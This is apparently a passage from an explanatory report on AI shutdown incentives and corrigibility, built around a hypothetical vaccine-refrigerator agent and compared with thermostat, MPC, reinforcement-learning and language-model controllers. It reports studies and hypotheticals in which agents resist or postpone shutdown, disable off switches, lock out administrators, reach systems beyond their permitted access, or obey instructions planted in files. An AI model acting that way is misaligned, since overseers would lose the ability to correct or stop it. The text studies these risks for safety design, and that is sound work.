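The example and Saklakov's model both assume that an attempt to disable the switch always works. A real attempt might fail and cause someone to shut the system down immediately. If a failed attempt leaves the system with no points, trying is worthwhile over 100 steps only if the chance of success is above about 68 percent. Over 33 steps, the chance would have to be 99.8 percent. Over 1,000 steps, an 11 percent chance would be enough, because without an attempt the system would expect to earn only 99 of the 1,000 points available.

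Planning further ahead also weakens other deterrents. If a designer adds a 40-point penalty for tampering to the existing 5-point loss, the system will leave the switch alone when it plans 100 steps ahead but tamper with it when it plans 1,000 steps ahead. If the system doesn't discount future points, a long enough planning period will outweigh any fixed penalty. A rule that excludes tampering regardless of the gain avoids this problem, but the system still has to recognise every action that amounts to tampering.

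Shutdown might also do no harm to the condition. Telang and colleagues describe how an agent can arrange for another agent to maintain a condition and then suspend its own goal, as an airline might pay an engine manufacturer to maintain its engines. If the vaccine agent earned points whenever the vaccines were cold, regardless of who cooled them, a reliable successor would remove most of its reason to keep itself running. Over 100 steps, disabling the switch would gain it less than 5 points if there were at least an 87 percent chance that a successor would take over at once and do the job just as well. Changing the score, for example by not counting time spent switched off, could also remove the incentive.

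Shutdown in the example is random, but people usually have reasons for switching things off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, considers a robot that is unsure whether an action would do good or harm, and a person who can switch it off first. If the person makes this choice rationally, the robot never has an incentive to disable the switch, because a shutdown prevents only actions that would have done harm. But the robot's incentive to keep the switch working shrinks as it becomes more confident that its action is good. A system with no doubt that "1 point for each cold step" is the right goal has nothing to learn from an administrator who wants to switch it off.

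Designers could instead compensate the system for being shut down. In the example, they could give it a point for every step it would have missed. The system would then gain nothing by disabling the switch and would still lose 5 points for doing so. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that a simple version of this idea is fragile. An agent that loses slightly by avoiding the button will let people shut it down. But if it could gain slightly more than that by using the button's parts for something else, it would disable the button. For example, the vaccine agent might dismantle its off switch to get a relay for repairing a compressor.

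### Habits that don't depend on planning

A system can also resist shutdown without calculating anything, if its training has favoured behaviour that keeps it running. Suppose we train many versions of a controller in simulated runs of 1,000 steps, with the same 1 percent risk of shutdown. None of them looks more than ten steps ahead, but some happen to disable the switch at the start, perhaps through random variation. Those versions score 995 points each, while the others average 99. Training that keeps the highest scorers would soon produce controllers that routinely disable the switch. Limiting the controller's lookahead wouldn't prevent this, because training selects versions by their score over the whole run.

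Like the homeostat, such a controller would keep an arrangement because it had worked, without representing why. It could develop a habit of disabling its off switch only if the simulation included a switch that someone used and a way to disable it. Designers can leave either out, or stop rewarding the controller for what happens after it disables the switch.

Training could also lead a system to value something that was only a means to an end. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a person wants an agent to shut down, so steps towards shutdown are useful. If the agent has learnt to value those steps in themselves, it may avoid shutdown so that it can keep taking them.

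In recent tests, language models have sometimes carried on when told to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request at various points in recordings of AI agents doing programming work, then asked seven models to continue from there. Each model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply between 0.8 and 3.6 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent on any set.

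The reasons the models gave don't point to a single cause. On one set of tasks, 52 percent of noncompliant responses gave no reason, as one would expect if the models had a habit of finishing the job. In 12 to 26 percent of noncompliant responses, depending on the task set, the model wrote that the task took priority. Some models treated a warning about their budget as a deadline and tried to work faster. Biyani and colleagues caution that these statements don't establish why the models acted as they did, so the results can't show whether the models acted from habit or planning.

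The tests also covered only how models respond once a shutdown request has arrived. A model that manipulated its operator into never asking would have counted as fully compliant. People can deal with a model that ignores a request more easily than one that disables its off switch, because they can still cut the power. A hospital could therefore give its vaccine agent an off switch that works without the agent's cooperation.

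All the tasks in these tests were programming jobs, and upkeep might produce different results. Some models kept working because they had nearly finished, a reason that wouldn't apply to upkeep because it never ends. But a model that puts its task before a shutdown request could do so at any time during upkeep.

An upkeep agent also shouldn't obey every message that tells it to stop, since anyone who wanted to spoil the vaccines could send one. But if it can't tell who sent a request, it risks either ignoring its operator or obeying an impostor. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's non-compliance rate on the command-line tasks rose from zero to 23 percent. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Fable 5 stopped for one.

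### Threats that a system learns about

Leaving the off switch out of an agent's threat model works only if the agent doesn't later learn to treat shutdown as a threat. In White and colleagues' design, each agent estimates how likely an action is to succeed in the current conditions. A programmer can supply the estimates, but the agent can also base them on records of past outcomes. If the vaccine agent learned from the hospital's maintenance records, it might find that refrigerators often warmed up after an administrator logged in to shut down their controllers, and start treating administrators as a threat without being told to.

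A small risk of shutdown would be enough to give the agent a reason to resist. When the system in the worked example considers 100 steps, disabling the switch becomes worth 5 points at a shutdown risk of only about 0.1 percent per step. The probability of such rare events is hard to estimate, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues allows for, so the agent could easily underestimate or overestimate the risk.

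A system can't learn about permanent shutdown from its own experience, because it doesn't run afterwards. But it could learn about it from temporary shutdowns, the records of other machines or anything it reads. Language models are trained on text that mentions that computers can be switched off, so someone who builds an upkeep agent from a language model can't assume that the agent knows only about the threats listed in its instructions.

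### Actions that designers didn't expect

If an agent can only use a library of stored plans, its programmers can read its action space. Telang and colleagues mention that an agent could also plan for itself when its stored plans fail, looking for other ways to restore or protect its condition. This would help the vaccine agent in an unforeseen emergency, but it would also expand the agent's action space to every combination of commands that its computer accepts, most of which its designers might never have considered.

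They can also be wrong about what the computer accepts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, by the AI company Anthropic (2026), describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with it, which made the incidents possible. The tests were one-off tasks rather than upkeep, and Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond those tasks.

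If a hospital relies on its vaccine agent being unable to reach the off switch, it has to test this on the real network with the agent's real permissions. It has to repeat the test whenever the network or the permissions change, which could happen many times because the job has no end.

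## Heating control by prediction, learning and language models

Heating and cooling controllers have become far more capable, but their task is still to keep rooms comfortable. Researchers have given this task to programs that plan ahead, programs that learn from rewards and, in the past few years, large language models.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) adds the lookahead that a thermostat lacks. It repeats four steps:

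1. Measure the current state, such as the room temperature, and fetch forecasts of what the controller can't affect, such as the weather.
2. Use a model of the building to predict the results of possible sequences of actions over a fixed period, called the horizon.
3. Choose the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, which usually combines energy and discomfort.
4. Carry out only the first action, then start again with new measurements.

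Take the room used earlier, with 5 °C outside and 18 °C inside. Its owner will be home in three hours and wants 20 °C by then. If the controller decides once an hour whether to run the heater, it has eight possible plans, including these:

| Hour 1, hour 2, hour 3 | Hours of heating | Temperature on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Off, off, on | 1 | 17.5 °C |
| On, on, off | 2 | 19.6 °C |
| On, off, on | 2 | 19.8 °C |
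| Off, on, on | 2 | 20.1 °C |
| On, on, on | 3 | 22.4 °C |

The cheapest plan that reaches 20 °C is to wait an hour and then heat for two, so the controller leaves the heater off. An hour later it measures the room and plans again from the real temperature, which may be lower than predicted if someone has opened a window. MPC therefore still relies on feedback. A thermostat that held 18 °C until the owner walked in would reach 20 °C about an hour and a quarter late.

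Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested MPC in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. The controller planned 24 hours ahead in one-hour steps, using a model of the indoor temperature, the heat stored in the building, the weather, and the power used by a heat pump and a backup heater. Its objective combined the price of electricity, a charge for the day's highest power draw, and a penalty for straying from the occupants' schedule of 18 °C at night and 20 °C otherwise. The controller acted only by sending new set points to the thermostat, and a fixed rule blocked any below 17 °C.

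This controller could look ahead, but it lacked the other two features that a planner needs before it will disable its off switch. Its model contained no operator, network or power supply, so it couldn't represent a shutdown, and no set point it chose would have prevented one. The heating can also continue if the planner stops, because a thermostat can hold its last set point.

### Predicting when people are home

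In the 1990s, *The Neurothermostat*, by Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, described an early house controller that could switch a furnace on or off every ten minutes. It searched through the 4,096 possible sequences of decisions for the next two hours, and used a neural network and a lookup table to estimate the probability that the occupant would be home.

The program priced discomfort by how much work someone earning $28 an hour would lose in a cold house. In simulations that used eight months of real data on when one resident was home, energy and discomfort together cost $6.77 a day under the program and between $7.49 and $8.12 under three ordinary policies. When Mozer and colleagues tripled the weight on discomfort, the program's total rose to $7.05 a day and the other policies' totals to between $7.85 and $9.74.

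The Neurothermostat was a form of MPC with a learned predictor. It modeled the occupant only as home or away, and assumed that the indoor temperature did not affect which. This assumption simplified the calculation and also kept the planner from choosing temperatures to influence the occupant. The planner counted no discomfort when the house was empty, however cold it was. With the same objective and a more accurate model of people, a planner might have saved money by making the house so cold that the occupant left.

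### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, designers specify a numerical reward, and the controller learns by trial and error to choose actions that collect more of it over time. Some versions learn a model and plan with it, much as MPC does. Others learn only a rule that turns measurements into actions, and an engineer can't tell just by inspecting such a rule what it takes into account.

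Learning by trial and error would expose occupants to bad trials, as the homeostat's blind search would. Designers therefore usually train the controller in a simulation first or have it begin by imitating an existing controller. The controller Mulayim and colleagues tested in the Indiana house began by imitation. It used the same kind of thermal model, horizon and set-point control as their MPC, but adjusted its model and objective function every night.

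The two controllers ran for about a month each, in different winters. After adjusting for the weather, Mulayim and colleagues estimated that MPC saved 18.1 percent of the heat pump's energy compared with ordinary operation, and reinforcement learning saved 20.9 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals were wide, at 4 to 31 percent and 3 to 38 percent. Part of the saving came from keeping the house cooler. The average indoor temperature was 19.9 °C in ordinary operation, 19.1 °C with MPC and 18.3 °C with reinforcement learning, which drew three complaints of discomfort. Adjusting for indoor temperature as well reduced the estimated savings to 11.3 percent for MPC and 8.0 percent for reinforcement learning.

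At the end of the month, the learning controller's model also wrongly treated sunshine as cooling the house. Network or sensor faults interrupted the controller five times, for about seven days in total. Mulayim and colleagues warn that if such a system records a command that never reached the thermostat, it will learn from a false result. Designers therefore have a practical reason to represent network faults, which would be a first entry in the controller's threat model.

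A learning controller has more to adjust in a larger building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two live trials on commercial cooling plants, each lasting about three months. According to the survey, the controller chose twelve set points and switched equipment on and off. It saved 9 percent of the plant's energy in one trial and 13 percent in the other, while meeting comfort limits about as often as the existing controls. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. Switching the plant off would have maximized that reward, so the comfort limits were needed to keep it running.

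After training a controller, engineers can sometimes test mathematically whether it will stay within its limits. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) trained two controllers in a simulated home. One reduced comfort violations by 67 percent compared with fixed rules, and the other cut energy use by 27.6 percent. The first also passed such a test, with a margin of about 2 °C.

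### Language models as controllers

A language model can control a building without training on that building. At each step, a program writes the measurements and the goal as text. The model outputs settings in a fixed format, and a second program checks them before passing them on.

*Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) compared this approach with others in a simulated four-zone office in Tokyo over five summer weekdays. Every five minutes, the language models and a reinforcement-learning controller each set five dampers, a chilled-water valve and a fan. The baseline was a strong set of rules adapted from an industry guideline. The language models were GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model that a building owner could run on site.

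| Controller | Electricity | Time between 25 and 27 °C | Time with CO₂ at or below 1,000 ppm | Highest CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 417 kWh | 90.1% | 97.3% | 1,083 ppm |
| Reinforcement learning | 399 kWh | 97.6% | 99.98% | 1,007 ppm |
| GPT-5 (first of three runs) | 388 kWh | 97.4% | 95.0% | 1,033 ppm |
| gpt-oss-20b | 441 kWh | 83.0% | 88.2% | 1,201 ppm |

GPT-5 used the least electricity, but it brought in 7.8 percent less outdoor air than the rule-based controller and exceeded the CO₂ target more often. This may be partly because its instructions gave 1,000 ppm as a target and 1,050 ppm as the upper limit. After 10,000 simulated training episodes, the reinforcement-learning controller beat the rule-based controller on every measure in the table.

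The small model failed because it couldn't predict what its commands would do. In one log it wrote, "But we don't have dynamic model. We'll assume it's okay." Further training on the simulated results of its own suggestions didn't help. GPT-5 sometimes wrote down a forecast before acting. It once predicted that a zone would be at 25.8 to 26.0 °C five minutes later, and the simulator gave 25.82 °C.

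The same kind of training had worked on an easier problem in *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026). Language models scheduled a heat pump and cold thermal storage for a simulated office, where a single energy balance gave the effect of every action. Training reduced the emissions under an open model's schedule from 70.5 to 61.2 kg of CO₂, close to the optimum of 60.8 kg. The model chose only an hourly output level, and the design left ordinary control loops to carry it out.

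*ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows the structure of MPC but has a language model write the plan. An OpenAI model received a map of a simulated five-zone office and the last ten sets of measurements. Every 15 minutes it wrote a 75-minute plan for ten set points, and the program applied only the first step. Fixed rules took over when the model's reply was invalid, about once in 1,300 decisions.

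Bhatt and colleagues tested the system in Chicago, New York and Arizona for one week in January and one in June. In Chicago in January, occupants would have been uncomfortable 5.4 percent of the time under the language model, compared with 62 percent under a fixed seasonal schedule, 31 percent under reinforcement learning and 20 percent under MPC with a learned model. In June the schedule caused slightly less discomfort than the language model in all three places, but it used more energy. The language model's fees averaged $13.25 a week. At the 15 cents per kilowatt-hour that Mulayim and colleagues assumed, heating and cooling the office for the June week in Arizona would cost about $46, so the fees would add more than a quarter to the bill.

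### The controllers compared

| Controller | Horizon | What it models | What it can do | Who sets the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off thermostat | None | Nothing | Switch a heater | The occupant, with a dial |
| Neurothermostat | 2 hours | House temperature and whether someone is home | Switch a furnace | Researchers, through a cost formula |
| MPC in the Indiana house | 24 hours | House temperature, weather and heating power | Change a thermostat's set point | Occupants' schedule and researchers' cost weights |
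| Reinforcement learning in the Indiana house | 24 hours | The same, adjusted every night | Change a thermostat's set point | Occupants' schedule and researchers' reward |
| Reinforcement learning in the Tokyo simulation | No fixed end, but a reward 11.5 hours away counts half | No explicit model | Choose seven equipment settings | Researchers, through a reward |
| GPT-5 in the Tokyo simulation | Not fixed | Whatever it learned in training, plus a description of the equipment | Choose seven equipment settings | Researchers, through instructions |
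| ThermoLLM | 75 minutes | Whatever its language model learned in training, plus a map and recent history of the building | Choose ten set points | Researchers, through instructions |

The biggest change is in what the controllers model. An engineer can list every variable in the Indiana house's MPC and confirm that none represents an operator. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, which was trained on text about operators, budgets and off switches. Its designers can instruct it to plan for 75 minutes, but it can still make plans for next year. Three features can lead a planner to disable its off switch, and in the two language-model studies only the action space was still narrow by design. The models could output anything, but only valid equipment settings reached the simulated building.

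### Evidence from real buildings

These trials showed that prediction can be useful even when a controller has only a few settings to choose from. They produced no sign of a drive for power, but they are weak evidence about what the same controllers would do with more freedom. The researchers measured energy, comfort, air quality and running costs. A controller that could only move valves and set points had almost no way to act on any other goal, and the simulations contained no operator to resist.

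Experience in real buildings is limited, especially for language models. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies, published up to March 2026, on language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). They judged none ready for industry to adopt and found no sustained use in routine operation. Four studies had reached a pilot in a real building. Of the 15 that dealt mainly with control, 12 used only simulations. The main exception was a pair of studies in a real office, where a language model chose temperature settings for a total of about seven and a half weeks and reportedly cut energy use by 47.9 percent.

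Neubauer and colleagues conclude that language models are currently better suited to interpreting documents and advising operators than to running equipment by themselves. The review leaves out preprints and later work, so it doesn't reflect the newest models, but a more capable model wouldn't make up for the lack of field trials.

Older methods of advanced control have also seen little real-world adoption, as Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) note in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*. Learning systems do run in some buildings. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes one that adjusts cooling valves every five minutes. But of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, only 34 covered a whole building, and none of the others accounted for heat flowing in from neighbouring rooms when they reported savings.

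The omission can matter a great deal. Khabbazi and Kircher simulated a planner that controlled a quarter of a building during a cold snap. Heating that part cost 18 percent less, a saving of $1.83. But the planner had let it cool, so heat flowed in from the rest of the building, where heating cost $1.21 more. The whole building therefore saved only 62 cents, or about 1.5 percent of its bill. The planner's objective counted only the electricity for its own part, so drawing heat from the rest of the building added nothing to the cost it minimised. Its designers' omission of that cost was enough to make it take a resource from elsewhere, without any general drive to acquire resources.

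### Adding e-mail, purchasing and administrator rights

*LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) describes systems in which a language model breaks a goal into parts, chooses tools, and checks the results before choosing its next action. If the hospital put such a system in charge of its vaccine refrigerators and let it adjust only a set point, it would resemble the controllers in the table. Each further permission would make it more useful but would also give it a new way to protect its own operation.

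With e-mail, the controller could call out an engineer at night or urge an administrator to postpone a shutdown, and anyone able to e-mail it could try to change its instructions. With a purchasing account, it could order a spare compressor or rent computers to run a copy of itself. Because deliveries can take weeks, it would need to plan much further ahead than 75 minutes. With administrator rights, it could restart a crashed program, but it might also be able to edit the checks on its own commands or lock the account that can switch it off.

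The checks in the Tokyo simulation worked because a valve position is a number with a lower and an upper limit. No similarly simple test can show whether an e-mail is misleading or an order is necessary. The hospital could still limit which commands the system may give, if something outside the model enforces the limits. In tests for *Device Context Protocol* (2026), five language models issued 138 commands to reboot a lamp. Two interfaces that required a specific permission for that command rejected all 138, while interfaces without such permissions accepted them all. In a separate test with planted instructions, the models copied the text harmlessly into a label in 153 of 160 calls, but in the other seven they obeyed it and tried to reboot the lamp.

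Permissions like these can block a whole type of command, but they can't block only the bad purchases, so a member of staff would still need to approve each order.

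## Holding a range compared with maximising

A thermostat does nothing while the room is warm enough. A capable planner with the same kind of target might keep acting after meeting it, because it can also use the target to score predictions about the future. How much a modest target limits the planner may therefore depend on its permissions.

### The case for homeostatic goals

Living bodies keep quantities such as temperature and water within limits, a process known as homeostasis. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that AI systems should have to handle goals of this kind. In a homeostatic goal, each quantity has a comfortable range, and the score falls if the quantity is too low or too high. With a goal such as collecting gold, by contrast, more is always better.

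Pihlakas gives two main reasons for expecting homeostatic goals to be safer. Once a quantity is in its range, the system gains nothing by adding more, which reduces the incentive for extreme actions. A system with several such goals also can't make up for neglecting one by overdoing another, just as eating more doesn't make up for a lack of water.

One simple way to build in this balance is to square each quantity's distance from its target and add the squares to get a penalty. If food and water are each 4 units off, the penalty is 16 + 16 = 32. Bringing food to its target while water drifts to 8 units off raises the penalty to 64, although the distances add up to 8 in both cases.

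A vaccine refrigerator controller designed to hold the temperature within a range would have no reason to keep making the refrigerator colder. If it also had targets for electricity use and staff time, it would have to weigh a steadier temperature against both. These targets would not protect anything its designers left out.

### The broom and the last 0.1 percent

The enchanted broom in Soares's talk, published by MIRI, already has a modest goal, since more buckets add nothing to its score once the cauldron is full. Soares says it keeps fetching water because its program maximises its *expected* score, which equals the probability that the cauldron is full. At 99.9 percent, the program can still gain 0.001 of a point, so it should fetch another bucket if doing so carries no penalty.

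Replacing "full" with a range doesn't solve this. Suppose a refrigerator's temperature varies around 5 °C in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C. It would be outside the range of 2 to 8 °C about 0.27 percent of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.75 °C would cut this to about 0.006 percent. A planner that maximised time in range could reduce the variation by adding insulation or by stopping staff from opening the door.

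The squared penalty has the same effect. Its average value is

(average temperature − target)² + variance,

where the variance measures how widely the temperature is spread. Once the average is on target, the only way to lower the penalty is to reduce the variance by removing disturbances, and people are often the source of those. A homeostatic goal therefore limits how much of something a planner wants, but not how certain it wants to be of having the right amount.

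### Thresholds and a price on effort

Designers could specify what probability is high enough, or penalise the planner for each precaution. Suppose the vaccines have a 90 percent chance of staying cold through a stormy night, and each precaution cuts the remaining risk to a tenth of its previous level.

| Precautions | Chance of staying cold | Gain from the latest precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | – |
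| 1 | 99% | 9 percentage points |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 99.999% | 0.009 |

If precautions have no downside, a maximiser takes all four and looks for a fifth. If 99 percent is enough, the planner needs only one. If taking each precaution is as bad as losing half a percentage point, the planner takes two and stops, because the third would add less than half a point.

A threshold removes the need for further precautions, but it doesn't forbid them. Suppose three plans pass the 99 percent test: putting an engineer on call, hiring a generator, and locking every administrator out of the system. A planner that chose among them at random would lock out the administrators one time in three, and one that took the first passing plan it found might do the same. The designers therefore need a second rule for choosing among the plans that pass. They could prefer the plan that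 changes least, but they would then have to define what counts as a change.

If no ordinary plan reaches the threshold, only drastic ones will. This is more likely when the job is long. A 99 percent chance of keeping the vaccines cold every night for ten years requires an average failure risk of about 3 in a million per night. A threshold of 99 percent for each night is much easier to meet, but it allows a failure about once every hundred nights.

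A penalty on effort has a different weakness: drastic actions can take little effort. Locking out an administrator may take a single command. A one-off penalty also deters less on long jobs. Suppose the planner earns 1 point per cold night and loses 0.005 points for each precaution, the same penalty as before. If a precaution keeps working for 1,000 nights, the third one now gains 0.9 points, and the planner takes five, raising the chance of a cold night to 99.9999 percent. Applying the penalty every night would restore the original stopping point.

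A planner could also avoid the penalty by setting up a second program that isn't subject to it. The planner would incur the penalty once, for the setup, and the second program could then add precautions without limit. A planner with several goals might reject this, but only if it foresaw damage to its other goals. Soares describes a related danger inside a single system, where the overall goal is modest but a subprocess maximises something else, such as the efficient use of memory.

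### Agents with no preference about how long they run

If an upkeep planner loses a point for every cold night it misses, shutdown still counts against it under any of these changes. Soares considers a score whose expected value is the same whether or not someone presses the off button, and reports that this is equivalent to making the system certain that nobody will press it. Such a system wouldn't tamper with the button, but it would approve a software update that deleted the button's code as useless, or build other programs that ignored the button.

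Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests changing what the agent compares. A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, up to its shutdown, and its length is the number of steps in the run. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", and has two parts:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

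Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

A vaccine agent of this kind would prefer 100 steps with the vaccines cold throughout to 100 steps with the vaccines warm for ten of them. But it would have no preference between 100 cold steps and ten cold steps followed by shutdown. It wouldn't count the 90 missing steps as failures because it never compares runs of different lengths.

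This differs from giving both runs an equal score, because any small improvement to the longer run would then make the agent prefer it. Thornley compares the POST agent to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single scale of scores can represent these choices, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint. Thornley calls such preferences incomplete. Earlier theorems predicting that agents will usually care about when they shut down, including the one that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines, assume that preferences are complete.

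Thornley illustrates the effect with an agent that cares only about making paperclips and expects to shut down after either one step or two. If it resists shutdown, it loses one paperclip but is more likely to run for two steps.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of running for only one step | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips in a one-step run | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips in a two-step run | 3 | 2 |
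| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares runs only with others of the same length, which here is one or two steps. Allowing shutdown gives more paperclips at both lengths, so the agent allows it.

### Conditions and objections

POST alone doesn't guarantee this choice. Thornley's proof also requires the following:

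- The agent has preferences between gambles only if they give some chance to exactly the same run lengths.
- If it has no preference between several outcomes, it won't pay to make one of them more likely. Someone who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally has no reason to bribe the ice-cream seller.
- It never picks an option when it prefers another that is available.
- Resisting shutdown is costly. For every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every possible run length and better at one or more.

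Under these conditions, the system in the earlier shutdown calculation would not tamper with its off switch, however far ahead it planned, as long as tampering made shutdown less likely but not impossible. It would lose 5 points by tampering and gain nothing, whatever the run length.

The agent can still invest in the future. In another of Thornley's examples, one action earns $1 now and nothing later, while the other earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. If the agent meets a further condition on how it combines run lengths, it adds the totals for each length and ignores how likely each length is. Across the short and long runs, the first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. A vaccine agent could likewise order a spare compressor that might arrive after its shutdown.

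Thornley proposes training such agents by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, while hiding from them which lengths they chose before. He reports that this worked well when he and his co-authors tried it on some simple reinforcement-learning agents, but this is limited support for a proposal about much more capable systems.

The condition that an agent must give something up to resist shutdown can fail. Thornley imagines a paperclip agent that builds its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. The agent gives up nothing extra by blocking the button, so its lack of preference about run length doesn't stop it. Thornley replies that people can provide several ways to shut the agent down, which makes the agent very unlikely to block them all by chance.

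That reply is weaker for upkeep, because many events that would shut down the agent would also warm the vaccines. A generator that protects the refrigerator from power cuts might also keep the agent's computer running after someone cuts the mains. A lock on the plant room would also protect both. The hospital would therefore need at least one off switch that the agent has no reason to affect while protecting the refrigerator.

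In a second problem case, the agent treats surviving an attempt at resistance as evidence that it is powerful, so it expects 10 paperclips from a two-step run in which it resists, compared with 3 if it allows shutdown. Resisting is now worse in one-step runs but better in two-step runs, and its total across both is 10, compared with 4 for allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, its chance of avoiding early shutdown rises by only 0.01 percentage points. His reply is less reassuring where an attempt that takes little effort, such as a single command that locks an account, could succeed.

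The agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley argues that exact copies would share its lack of preference, and that removing this feature without losing other abilities would probably require retraining, which people could watch for. But a vaccine agent with a purchasing account might be able to rent a system that never had the feature.

### Language models that have to hold a level

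A system with a suitable goal still has to keep following it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue*, using text-only simulations with two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each of four tasks. At every step it received the current levels, its latest rewards and its earlier replies, then replied with one or two whole numbers.

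| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep one level near a target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both often failed, usually by pushing one level far too high |
| Harvest a crop that regrows more slowly when little is left | GPT-4o mini's harvests oscillated needlessly, and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |
| Divide ten units per step between two totals that bring diminishing rewards | Both tended to put everything into one total |

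In the two-level task, each target was 100. The models couldn't subtract, so the right response to an excess was to reply with zero and wait for random changes to bring the level down, just as a thermostat that can heat but not cool stays off when a room is too warm. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within 10 of their targets in the readings that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print from the first 41 steps. It then kept adding to the second level, which was 232 above its target by step 96. In another run, its additions grew from 15 to 20, 25 and 30, then kept rising, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 at a time. The level ended almost 11,000 above its target.

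Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report failure rates, but they published the raw logs from which others could calculate them. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that failures began at different steps and affected either level, so averages would hide the pattern. They add that some runs succeeded to the end, but a model that began to fail usually didn't recover. The printed runs were chosen to illustrate failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often failures happen.

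Pihlakas also tested agents that had to move around a small grid to find food. One version rewarded every meal, and others penalised both hunger and overeating. These are the average scores when the layout changed between episodes:

| Agent | More food is always better | Keep food in range | Keep food and drink in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| Best of nine reinforcement-learning set-ups | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
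| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

GPT-4o mini matched the handwritten rules when it only had to eat as much as possible, but did worse than random moves when it had to stay in range. It had only one test run per task, though, and we can't tell from the combined scores whether it overate or starved. The handwritten rules succeeded, so a simple program could do the task without learning.

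Both models are now old. In the Tokyo office simulation, GPT-5 kept temperature and carbon dioxide within their targets most of the time, which suggests that newer models can manage more than one quantity. But that simulation didn't repeat the BioBlue tasks, so it can't show whether newer models would avoid the same runaways.

### Drift, misunderstanding or maximising

The models often handled the two-level task correctly for many steps before failing, so a simple misunderstanding doesn't explain those failures well. It may explain some of the failures on the diminishing-rewards task. According to levitation-opensource's *BioBlue* project page, Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly succeeded at that task once its instructions stated that balancing the two totals was beneficial. GPT-4o mini still sometimes put everything into one total even with the same hint.

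The failures look like maximising, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may assume by default that more of something always brings more reward. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the instructions told the models to "optimise for the best rewards" and the rewards depended on the action itself as well as on the level. But the task set no upper limit on what a model could add in one step, so a model trying to make the level as high as possible could have replied with a million at once. Adding five more each time looks more like continuing a number sequence.

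A differently worded abstract of *BioBlue* favours the explanation that the models increasingly base their actions on the pattern of their recent replies instead of the original instructions. Such drift would produce the same results as maximising and would explain the repeated and steadily growing numbers, but the abstract doesn't explain why the problem appeared only in tasks with more than one objective. Running out of room for the conversation can't be the cause, because the models were far from that limit when they began to fail.

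Researchers could test whether the model was copying its earlier replies by hiding those replies from it. Each step's readings contain enough information to choose the right action, so a model that was copying itself should improve, while one that was maximising would have no obvious reason to stop.

Members of a group can also overuse a resource because of their incentives. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats language-model agents' overuse of a shared energy reserve as a coordination failure. It compares their behaviour with two calculated benchmarks, one that counts the benefits to the whole group and one in which each user counts only its own. In the second, a user can take too much without drifting from its goal, because its goal leaves out the harm to everyone else.

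The models in BioBlue could only output numbers and had no operator to resist, so their runaways are not evidence of dangerous agency. The same failure would still matter in a vaccine refrigerator, where a controller that kept adding cooling would freeze the vaccines. A separate program could have stopped the two-level runaways by following a thermostat's rule and rejecting any addition while a level was above its range.
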